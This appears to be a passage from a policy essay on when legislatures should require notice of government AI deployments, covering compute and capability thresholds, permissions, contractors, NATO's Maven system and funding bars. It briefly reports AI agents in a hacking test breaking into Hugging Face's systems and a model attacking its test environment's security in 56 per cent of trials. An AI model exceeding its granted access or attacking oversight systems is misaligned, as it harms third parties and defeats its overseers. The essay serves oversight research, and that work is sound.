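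Perplexity doesn't depend on how anyone scores cheating, but it leaves out much of what makes a model capable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came after the initial training. A perplexity trigger would have missed that progress. Scores are also hard to compare between companies that divide text into pieces differently. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article relaying TechCrunch's reporting, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

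### The developer's own danger level

A legislature could avoid choosing a test by relying on the ratings that developers give their own models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a coming model called Astra. On 1 September OpenAI gave the model that rating, its first at this level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

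1. It can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
2. It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

These conditions are closer to what legislators worry about than any count of operations. But one company's rating is hard to match to a legal category. A law that named OpenAI's "Critical" level would miss an equally dangerous model from a company that uses a different scale. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* concedes that the company makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers use comparable standards.

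Timing is also a difficulty, because OpenAI took 25 days to move its assessment of Astra from "cannot rule out" to "Critical". A ministry that started using the model during that time would have had no Critical model to report. The rating also describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", and OpenAI tested it with more access to its hacking abilities than ordinary customers get. A ministry with the ordinary version could argue that it hadn't deployed a Critical system, although OpenAI applies the rating to the whole model.

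The developer can also change how the levels are defined. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework that defines its levels. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), published the day before, covered a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes. If a statute relied on this framework, a private company could change when the duty applies by rewriting the framework, just as the Pentagon could if a statute relied on its Directive 3000.09.

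OpenAI did publish a rating that delayed its own product, but it might be less willing to publish a top rating if doing so also brought its government customers under closer scrutiny. The legislature could instead copy the two conditions into the law and have a public testing body apply them, though somebody would still have to decide what "many" and "well-protected" mean.

### Use and effects

A trigger based on use would cover AI that contributes to lethal force, surveillance or nuclear command, whatever model the government chose. It would go out of date slowly, because what counts as lethal force doesn't depend on which models exist. Epoch AI suggests that policymakers could regulate the riskiest applications if they can no longer rely on compute.

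The government decides what a system is for, so it can avoid the duty by renaming the work. With general-purpose models, unlike most older technology, the use can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose an army buys a chatbot to help analysts write reports. An officer later pastes in intercepted messages and asks which of six houses a militant is probably in. The army has now used the chatbot to choose a target, but nobody bought a targeting system or signed an authorisation for one.

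A list of uses also can't include a use that nobody foresaw. A duty to notify based on actual effects, like one of the measures in section 395, would cover harm that no official had intended or imagined. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* likewise says that reports of AI accidents can reveal sources of harm that regulators hadn't listed. It also notes some evidence that compliance with mandatory reporting is low in other areas, such as reactions to vaccines. Effects work better as a backstop than as the main trigger, because the notice always comes after the damage.

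### Permissions

Permissions determine which networks a system can alter, which weapons it can fire, what money it can spend and what data it can collect without a person's approval. They explain much of the difference between a chatbot and an agent running on the same model. Epoch AI notes that tools can improve a model's performance with no extra training, which the current compute thresholds miss. Developers already take access into account. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that at each stage the company judges whether its protections are enough for a model's "capabilities and access".

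The government also controls an agent's permissions, but it can't easily keep them off the record. An agent needs an account, a password or a network connection, and a well-run computer system logs who granted each one and when. An inspector who finds that an agent can issue commands to machines outside the government doesn't have to settle whether the work is "research". A rule based on permissions also goes out of date slowly, since the power to launch a missile is just as serious when a newer model holds it.

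The simplest way to avoid a duty triggered by an agent's permissions is to add a human who approves its actions in name only. If an officer must click "approve" before each step, and does so 400 times an hour, the agent formally does nothing without approval. A drafter could require that the officer have enough time and information to refuse, though this is harder to check than the agent's access rights. A unit could also split the access among several agents, so the law should count together the permissions of all agents working on the same task.

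An agent may also gain access that nobody has granted it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A list of the permissions officials had granted wouldn't have shown that risk. The duty should therefore cover access that an agent obtains for itself, from the moment the government discovers it.

Computer records also will not expose a government determined to falsify them. Ansari rated 20 technical methods of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but he found none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A permissions rule would still need inspectors with a legal right to see the systems.

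### Three deployments

Suppose a legislature is considering five triggers for the duty: training compute of 10^25 operations, a 24-hour time horizon under METR's standard method, a developer's top danger level, a list of uses (lethal force, surveillance and nuclear command), and a list of permissions like the one above. The government has three systems.

Foreign ministry analysts use a chatbot to summarise newspapers. It runs on a very large new model that has a time horizon of 30 hours and that its developer rates as critically dangerous for hacking. The chatbot can read what the analysts paste in but can't act on anything.

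A military unit has given the **network agent** tools and stolen passwords for a foreign port's computers, and the agent can alter those computers without asking permission. It runs on an older, freely available model that took 6 × 10^24 operations to train. The unit has trained the model further for hacking, but its time horizon on general software tasks is only eight hours, and nobody has rated how dangerous it is.

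**The targeting model** ranks buildings for the air force to bomb, and an officer approves each one. The model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train and has a six-hour time horizon and a middling danger rating.

| Trigger | Chatbot | Network agent | Targeting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Notice | No notice | Notice |
| Measured capability | Notice | No notice | No notice |
| Developer's danger level | Notice | No notice | No notice |
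| Use | No notice | No notice | Notice |
| Permissions | No notice | Notice | No notice |

The three triggers based on the model are over-inclusive, because they all require notice of a newspaper summariser, and under-inclusive, because they all fail to cover the agent inside a foreign port. The results in those rows depend on the model used, which is part of the problem. If the unit moved its agent to a larger model, all three rules might cover it, even though its task and access had not changed.

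The use trigger doesn't cover the agent because attacking a port isn't on the list of uses. The legislature could add cyber operations, as Senator Gillibrand's bill does, but the unit might then classify a month of copying files as intelligence gathering. The permissions trigger doesn't cover the targeting model because an officer makes each decision, and changing the list of permissions wouldn't help.

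The best rule would require notice if a system meets either the use test or the permissions test. A rule that required both would cover none of the three. The either-or rule would still have gaps. For example, if an analyst got the chatbot to write attack code and a soldier then ran it, the chatbot might meet neither test, though the existing rules on cyber operations would cover the soldier's actions.

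It would also cover too much software without limits. Payroll software makes payments without human approval, and antivirus programs delete files. The legislature could exclude software that follows fixed instructions, and set minimums for the amount of money and the number of machines involved. Compute and capability would still be useful for deciding which models to test, and the results would go into the notice. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that different kinds of threshold have distinct functions and can't substitute for each other.

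### When a change needs a new notice

A single notice soon goes out of date. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. On 29 September OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on "dots" to Astra's safety documentation. Dots are always-on agents that run on the same model, so a rule that covered only new models would have missed this change.

One way to define a substantial change is by how much computing it used. California's legislature tried this in a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered fine-tuning, which is extra training on specialised data. A fine-tuned copy of a covered model would have become a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that fine-tuning should count towards a compute threshold once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original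 training compute.

For a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, both tests set the threshold at 3 × 10^25. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which here means less than 2 × 10^24. A military unit could therefore turn a general model into a hacking specialist with less than a fifteenth of the computing that would trigger either test. Pistillo and Villalobos chose 15 per cent with general ability in mind, which fine-tuning usually changes little. But fine-tuning can greatly improve a narrow skill, and that skill may be what makes the model dangerous.

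METR uses a more practical test when it decides whether a new model is only a small step from the last. It looks for risk-critical changes to "affordances, architectures or training incentives", where affordances are roughly what the system is able to reach and do. Senator Slotkin's bill applies a similar test to weapons that have a waiver. For government systems in general, a change could count as substantial in any of these cases:

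1. The system gains a listed permission, or officials remove a step at which a person had to approve its actions.
2. Officials start using it for a listed purpose, or against a new class of target.
3. Someone replaces or retrains the model, and it then fails a safety test that the previous version passed.
4. Someone switches off a safeguard that an earlier notice described.

The third case is necessary because two models with the same permissions can behave very differently. OpenAI gave its models hacking tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own results, from tests without its usual safeguards, but a committee would want to know if a ministry had switched an agent from Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol.

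The law should also require each new version to be compared with the last one reported to the legislature. If each version were compared only with the one before, a ministry could make a large change in ten small steps without ever having to give notice.

### Too many notices

If each of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects changed its model every six weeks and every change required a notice, the defence committees would receive about 2,600 notices a year, or 50 a week, and would probably stop reading them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that reporting systems in other fields have sometimes lost useful information in noise, and recommends starting with a narrow set of events and widening it after reviewing the reports.

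Officials who dislike oversight can also use this argument to keep the list short. A committee can ignore extra notices, but a short list could leave it without one it needs. Software could help sort the notices, and after an accident even an unread notice could show what the government knew.

Two levels of reporting would largely meet both concerns. The ministry would log every change, give the committee's staff access to the full log, and send the committee a summary each quarter. Only a new listed use, a new listed permission or another substantial change would require a separate notice within 48 hours. If one change in 20 qualified, the 2,600 notices would fall to 130, or two or three a week. One in 20 is a guess, so the committee should use the first year's logs to check whether the list is too narrow.

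## Reaching contractors and alliances, and giving the rule force

Even a well-chosen trigger fails if the rule covers only systems the government runs itself. A company could run the agent in the foreign port, and a private camera network did much of the face recognition for police in New Orleans. Alliances now own AI systems too. In 2025 NATO bought one for military planning and targeting, and national parliaments have learned little about it.

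### NATO's Maven system

On 25 March 2025 NATO's technology agency, the NCIA, bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. According to the NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the system uses large language models and other AI to improve "intelligence fusion and targeting" and planning, and to speed up decisions. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that American commands around the world already used Maven heavily and that NATO didn't disclose what it paid.

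NATO took only six months from stating what it needed to buying Palantir's Maven system, and announced the purchase 20 days later. The allies had agreed to buy it without competing bids, according to Rozouvan in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, so each government took part in a decision that its own parliament could have required it to report. By August 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre (2025) was training staff on what it called the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for war. Janes quotes a vice admiral who said NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

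The Netherlands hosts one of the headquarters that use Maven, and Dutch legislators have repeatedly asked about Palantir. In September 2025 the defence ministry confirmed that Dutch forces used the company's software to work with NATO partners during military operations. It refused to name the units, in a reply printed in *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FvD) aan de Minister van Defensie* (2025), published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. Two members of the house had asked in August whether the country was using Palantir indirectly through bodies such as NATO, and how parliament could control this. The justice minister replied on 23 September, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Van Vroonhoven en Six Dijkstra (beiden NSC)* (2025). He repeated the statement about NATO partners but did not answer the question about parliamentary control.

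The answers also depended on which minister was asked. In August 2025 the justice minister left out of his answer contracts for Palantir software that the military police had used at the border. His ministry released a contract only after a freedom of information request. Van Weel (2026), in *Antwoord van minister Van Weel (Justitie en Veiligheid)*, explained that border control had been another minister's responsibility at the time, and that his ministry had no central list of the government's contracts with the company. The omission may have been an honest result of how ministries divided their work, but the answer still did not cover what another ministry had bought.

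In June 2026 a member of the Dutch parliament asked why it hadn't been told enough, or early enough, about the armed forces' dependence on Palantir. *Schriftelijke beantwoording vragen commissiedebat materieel van 3 juni 2026*, the reply from defence state secretary Boswijk (2026), described the military's need for the software but didn't explain why parliament hadn't been better informed. Three weeks later, he wrote in a letter, *Tweesporenbeleid ‘AI-Decision Support System’* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026), that the core of a European replacement would probably be working by mid-2028. Until then, only vetted Palantir employees with Dutch nationality may access the network, the data must stay in a cloud under Dutch control, and Palantir's staff may not take part in operations. The letter describes no safeguards for data that Dutch forces might supply to a NATO system.

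Dassen's motion (*Motie van het lid Dassen*, 2026) asked the government to stop using Palantir within two years and pointed out that Maven lets different countries' weapon systems work together. In September the government gave NATO cooperation as one reason for keeping the software for now (Van der Burg, *Beantwoording Kamervragen Palantir*, 2026). None of these official answers explained what NATO's own Maven does, what it cost or what data Dutch forces give it.

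The German government told legislators in January 2026 that neither the UN nor the EU has a mechanism for a final review of whether AI targeting systems comply with the laws of war (Bundestag, *Einsatz von KI-gestützten Zielsystemen im militärischen Kontext und völkerrechtliche Implikationen*, 2026). States that have ratified a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions must review their own new weapons and methods of warfare. That duty falls on states, so it's unclear who would review a system that NATO owns.

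### A model rule

The table sets out a rule that Congress could pass. A covered system is one that meets either the use test or the permissions test described above.

| Clause | What it would require | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the system | The rule applies if a US agency runs a covered system, or if anyone else runs one on the agency's behalf, with its money or at its request | Memorandum M-25-21 for work on an agency's behalf; section 127e for money; the bill that President Bush vetoed in 1990 for requests |
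| Results | The rule applies if an agency agrees, even orally, to receive a covered system's results regularly | San Francisco's 2019 ordinance |
| Alliances | The rule applies if the government gives staff, money, models or data to a multilateral body's covered system, or agrees to its purchase | Section 8(c) of the War Powers Resolution, for staff only |
| Notice | The head of the department signs a determination and sends it to the relevant committees 15 days before first use, or up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances | Section 127e; Gillibrand's bill |
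| Third parties | The notice names every company, ally or alliance involved and describes its part | The 1991 covert action law, which doesn't require names |
| Subcontractors | Companies that run the system, supply its model or hold its records must keep logs, report incidents within 72 hours, admit inspectors and impose the same terms on subcontractors that do such work | Gillibrand's bill for incidents; NSPM-11 for reaching subcontractors |
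| Waivers | The head of the department may waive the rule for one system for 90 days; an extension needs a joint resolution | The cap on personnel in Colombia |
| Expiry | The agency must stop using the system after a year unless it sends a new notice with new test results | The yearly renewal of national emergencies |
| Money | No agency may spend anything on a covered deployment without the notice | The 1991 covert action law |

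The signed determination comes from *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks 2023). Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has worked as a lawyer for the National Security Council, proposed that the president sign an "AI Determination" before an agency uses a high-risk tool. The president would have to conclude that the tool is necessary for national security, that its use would be lawful and that the benefits outweigh the risks. Committees would receive prompt notice, and later reports of significant failures and changes. A president who has signed for a tool can't easily blame a subordinate when it fails. The model rule uses Deeks's alternative of cabinet-level signatures, because a president with dozens of determinations to sign would probably stop reading them.

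A signature doesn't guarantee a good legal review. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* points out that government lawyers may not know which factors an algorithm is weighing, or whether a statute written for human decision-makers allows software to decide. The determination should therefore record what the lawyers could not establish.

Deeks's proposal would cover tools that pose a significant risk to life, or whose exposure could seriously damage American diplomatic or military relations. The port agent would qualify. But officials would judge in secret how damaging exposure might be, whereas an inspector can check an agent's permissions.

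Her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, argues that secret government work and opaque AI together make oversight much harder. It also proposes a ban on AI in nuclear command and a joint congressional committee on AI. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, objects that notice rules assume separate actions, while a battlefield system may run continuously. The model rule partly avoids this by requiring notice of each deployment rather than each decision. But a single notice might then cover thousands of strikes, so the quarterly summaries should include how often officers used or rejected the system's suggestions.

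The notice should also state who can switch the system off. In February 2026 a British legislator asked whether Palantir could shut down the system that manages the defence ministry's data. The minister replied that contractual controls keep the data under the ministry's control (Pollard, 2026, *Ministry of Defence*). Legislators can't check such an answer without seeing the contract.

A flow-down clause is a contract term that a contractor must also impose on its subcontractors. AI services need such clauses because several companies often share the work. Suppose the army hires a security firm, which rents a model from its developer and runs it on a cloud company's servers. If only the security firm has duties, the cloud company can delete its logs, and the developer needn't tell anyone that the model has started deceiving its users. The model rule covers only companies that run the system,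 supply its model or hold its records, so it excludes suppliers such as a firm that sells cooling equipment to the cloud company.

Drafters can easily forget to specify how a rule reaches subcontractors. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would give the government default rights over certain technical data and software but doesn't address how those rights reach subcontractors.

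Incidents outside government deployments would need a separate law. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after it receives a report of a serious incident.

### Four attempts to avoid it

**The military unit pays a company to run the agent as a service.** The company sends its own agent into the foreign port from its own servers. Section 395 arguably doesn't apply, but the model rule does, because the company is acting on the unit's behalf and with the unit's money. Even if the company called its product a monthly shipping report, the clause on regular results would still apply. The rule wouldn't cover a single report that the company produced on its own initiative and then offered for sale.

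This clause would reduce secrecy somewhat, since more people at more companies would know that a government customer has special terms. Leaving the operation's purpose out of the contracts could limit this loss of secrecy. The 48-hour exception would protect urgent operations from delay, but some AI developers might refuse to admit inspectors, which would leave the military with fewer suppliers.

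**An alliance owns the system.** American officers who use the Maven targeting system at NATO's main headquarters probably fall under the exception for headquarters staff in section 8(b) of the War Powers Resolution. That exception was reasonable when such staff mostly wrote plans, but they now use targeting systems too, so the model rule omits it.

Money is harder to trace, because if NATO pays for a system from a common budget, a government can say it contributed to the alliance and not to the system. The model rule therefore also applies when the government agrees to the purchase, as NATO's members did with Maven. Under this rule, Congress would have heard of Maven before NATO started using it.

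The rule wouldn't bind NATO itself. Congress could learn what the United States contributes, but it couldn't order the alliance to hand over logs or test results. If all 32 members passed similar laws, details of a shared targeting system would reach dozens of committees, and a leak from any of them could harm every member. The rule requires notice, not consent, so it wouldn't let one legislature withdraw part of a crew at the start of a war, the outcome allies feared after the German ruling on AWACS aircraft. It would also give legislators much less power than the Bundestag has.

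**An ally runs the agent on request.** US officials ask an ally's intelligence service to disable the port's cranes. The model rule requires notice of the request itself. Bush objected in 1990 that nobody could tell which conversations would count as requests. The rule should therefore exclude conversations about whether an ally would be willing or able to help, and require officials to put any request in writing within 48 hours. Officials could still avoid the requirement by hinting, or an ally could volunteer. The clause on regular results would cover such help only if the ally provided it regularly.

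This clause would damage allies' trust more than any other. An ally may agree to help only if very few people know, and its own parliament may not have heard of the operation. Congress could let the executive send the committees everything except the ally's name, which would go only to the eight leaders who receive restricted notices of covert action. Some allies would probably still refuse to help.

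**An official keeps renewing a waiver.** The model rule prevents this by ending a waiver after 90 days unless Congress passes a joint resolution. An agency might rename the system and issue a new waiver, so the rule should count systems that do the same task as a single system. The time limit would slow the agency only slightly, because it can keep running the system after the waiver ends by giving notice and meeting the other duties. The limit would be much more disruptive if the waiver excused a missing approval, because a deadlocked Congress could then force soldiers to stop using a system in the middle of a war.

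### Money and the Bergdahl transfer

A funding bar makes spending illegal if the government hasn't given notice. On 31 May 2014 the Obama administration sent five detainees from Guantanamo Bay to Qatar in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier held by the Taliban. One law required the defence secretary to notify eight congressional committees at least 30 days before any such transfer. A spending law barred the Pentagon from using its money for a transfer "except in accordance with" that requirement. The secretary's letters to the committees were dated the day of the transfer.

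GAO's *Department of Defense—Compliance with Statutory Notification Requirement* (2014) found that the Pentagon had no money legally available for the transfer because it hadn't given the required notice. By spending at least $988,400 on it, the Pentagon broke the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money that Congress hasn't provided. The Pentagon had argued that the transfer was lawful once the secretary had made certain findings about security, whether or not he had given notice. GAO rejected this because it would have made the notice requirement meaningless.

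GAO had reached a similar conclusion in 2010 about the Secret Service, which moved $5.1 million between programmes before giving notice. The law required 15 days' notice for amounts above $5 million.

GAO's 2014 decision could not reverse the exchange. GAO told the Pentagon to report its violation to the president and Congress, and the House passed a resolution that September condemning the failure to give notice. The Week's *GAO* reports that the Pentagon said it had a "fleeting opportunity" to save Bergdahl, and that the Justice Department had approved the exchange. A knowing and wilful violation of the Antideficiency Act is a crime, but the Justice Department would have had to prosecute officials for something it had approved, and no official faced charges.

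The Pentagon could make its main argument because the law on transfers didn't expressly make notice a condition of the secretary's power. The model rule should therefore state that no agency may deploy a covered AI system until it has given notice, and Congress should repeat the condition in its yearly spending laws.

A funding bar also works badly if an operation costs the government almost nothing. An agent that already runs on the Pentagon's computers may need little new money, though the bar would still apply to staff time and electricity. If an ally pays for everything, there may be no American spending to forbid, as the Reagan administration argued about the Saudi gift to the Contras. The rule would need penalties, like those O'Keefe proposes, for officials responsible for requests to allies.

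### Expiry and fast votes

Fifteen days' notice gives Congress time to object, but the president can veto a resolution against the deployment. For the most dangerous uses, Congress could instead require its own approval, as O'Keefe suggests for criminal investigation and domestic military deployment. Congress would then need a fast-track procedure like the one in Gillibrand's bill, so that a few members couldn't block a system by delaying the vote.

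Under O'Keefe's proposal, Congress could set an end date for an approval and make it void if the executive broke any of the conditions. The approval could permit security fixes and user interface improvements in advance, but forbid officials to adapt the system for a riskier purpose. Congress could also approve a small deployment first and expand it as confidence grew.

Someone would have to decide whether the executive had broken a condition. Congress probably couldn't give a GAO finding automatic effect, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give executive power to GAO's head, whom only Congress can remove. A court or an inspector general could decide instead, though a president can remove an inspector general.

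### Inspectors and whistleblowers

GAO took 69 days to answer the senators' request about the Bergdahl transfer, even though the basic facts were public. It also relied on the Pentagon for the dates and the amount spent. If an AI system were secret, GAO might not know there was anything to ask about.

Inspectors with access to the computers could find deployments that nobody had reported. Patel proposes minimum staffing for the offices that oversee AI inside national security agencies, and a way for those offices to communicate directly with congressional committees. She notes that the agencies' chief AI officers must both promote AI and check that it is safe, and suggests separating the two jobs. Deeks argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that outsiders with different perspectives and missions can help to counter bias.

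Committees would need experts to interpret what the inspectors found. O'Keefe's proposed office of AI experts would have separate staff for the majority and the minority, so each party would have advice it trusted. It would also have secure computers where members could try a system before voting on it.

Contractors' employees may be the only people outside the executive who know how a secret system behaves. The model rule should let them take evidence of a missing notice to the committees through an inspector general, and forbid their employer from punishing them for it. American law already gives intelligence employees and contractors a similar route for an "urgent concern". But in 2019 the acting director of national intelligence delayed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, after the Justice Department advised that it wasn't an "urgent concern" under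 the law. To prevent such delays, the model rule should require the inspector general to send the committees every complaint about a missing notice, and the agency should have no say in which ones qualify.

Additional reporting duties may not survive. According to Field, the draft defence bills for fiscal 2027 would eliminate about 40 existing ones. A duty that takes staff time and produces nothing that committees read is easy to cut, which is another reason to require few individual notices.

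### Systems that refuse or keep records

O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed that governments use only "law-following AIs", systems built to obey the law even when an official tells them to break it. Such systems could restore some of the restraint lost when software replaces soldiers and civil servants.

The main limit, as O'Keefe points out, is that laws have gaps. A clever system will be good at finding them, and using them is legal, so law-following AI could help to prevent breach but not avoidance. An agent that refused to enter a port without the required notice might still enter without notice for a company that the law doesn't cover.

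The agent also can't tell from the statute alone whether a notice has reached Congress, and its operators could lie to it. A simple technical check might work better than legal reasoning. The committee's staff could issue a digital receipt for each notice, and the agent would not start without a valid receipt or a valid emergency certificate, which would expire after 48 hours.

Congress would have to require this check by law. The D.C. Circuit has accepted a model's refusals as evidence of a supply chain risk, so a company that built the check voluntarily could lose its contracts. The check should happen before an operation starts, because a system that pauses for a legal check during a battle could get people killed.

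Record-keeping is a less ambitious measure and easier to test. O'Keefe suggests other AI systems could automate some of the reports to Congress, which would reduce the delays GAO found at the Pentagon. A contractor could keep a second copy of the log, so that no single official could quietly delete the record. Neither measure would work against a government that controlled all the computers and was willing to remove the safeguards.

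### Constitutional objections

In the Bergdahl case the Pentagon also told GAO that the notice requirement was unconstitutional as applied, because giving 30 days' notice would have interfered with the president's duty to protect Americans abroad and members of the armed forces. GAO declined to rule on the law's constitutionality, because it presumes that laws are constitutional and leaves such questions to the courts. Earlier that year a judge had dismissed a detainee's challenge to the same law because the detainee lacked standing.

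The argument has some force against a fixed 30-day wait when someone's life is at risk, but it's much weaker against the model rule, which lets the executive act first in extraordinary circumstances and give notice within 48 hours. The Constitution also gives Congress power to make rules for the armed forces and to control spending. Rules about which AI systems the military may deploy, and what it must report about them, fit those powers well. An order to switch off a particular system during a battle would look much more like taking command.

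Presidents sometimes win such disputes. When the case behind *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* returned to the Supreme Court, the Court held in 2015 that Congress couldn't make the executive issue passports that contradicted the president's position on the status of Jerusalem. But that decision concerned the recognition of foreign states, a power the Court considered the president's alone, so it doesn't establish that the president alone decides what Congress may know about the military's software.

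Another objection is that the president controls state secrets. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court wrote that the president's authority over national security information comes from the Constitution and doesn't depend on a statute. But the case was about a worker's security clearance, and the Court left room for cases in which Congress has specifically provided otherwise. Congress's intelligence committees already receive the president's findings on covert action under the 1991 law. A classified notice about an AI system would be a similar demand, though requiring it to name an ally would go further than that law does.

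Presidents can also announce their objections when they sign a law. In December 2013 President Obama signed the law on detainee transfers and declared that it would violate the separation of powers "in certain circumstances". Five months later he carried out the exchange without giving the required notice. A signing statement doesn't change the law, but Congress can take it as a warning that the president may not comply.

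The model rule could require an administration to send Congress a second warning within 48 hours whenever it relies on the Constitution to withhold an AI notice. The attorney general has had a similar duty since 2002, to report any policy of not enforcing or applying a federal law because the executive considers it unconstitutional. The warning wouldn't need to describe the AI system, so a president who objected to sending it would have to argue that Congress has no right to know when he is disregarding one of its laws.
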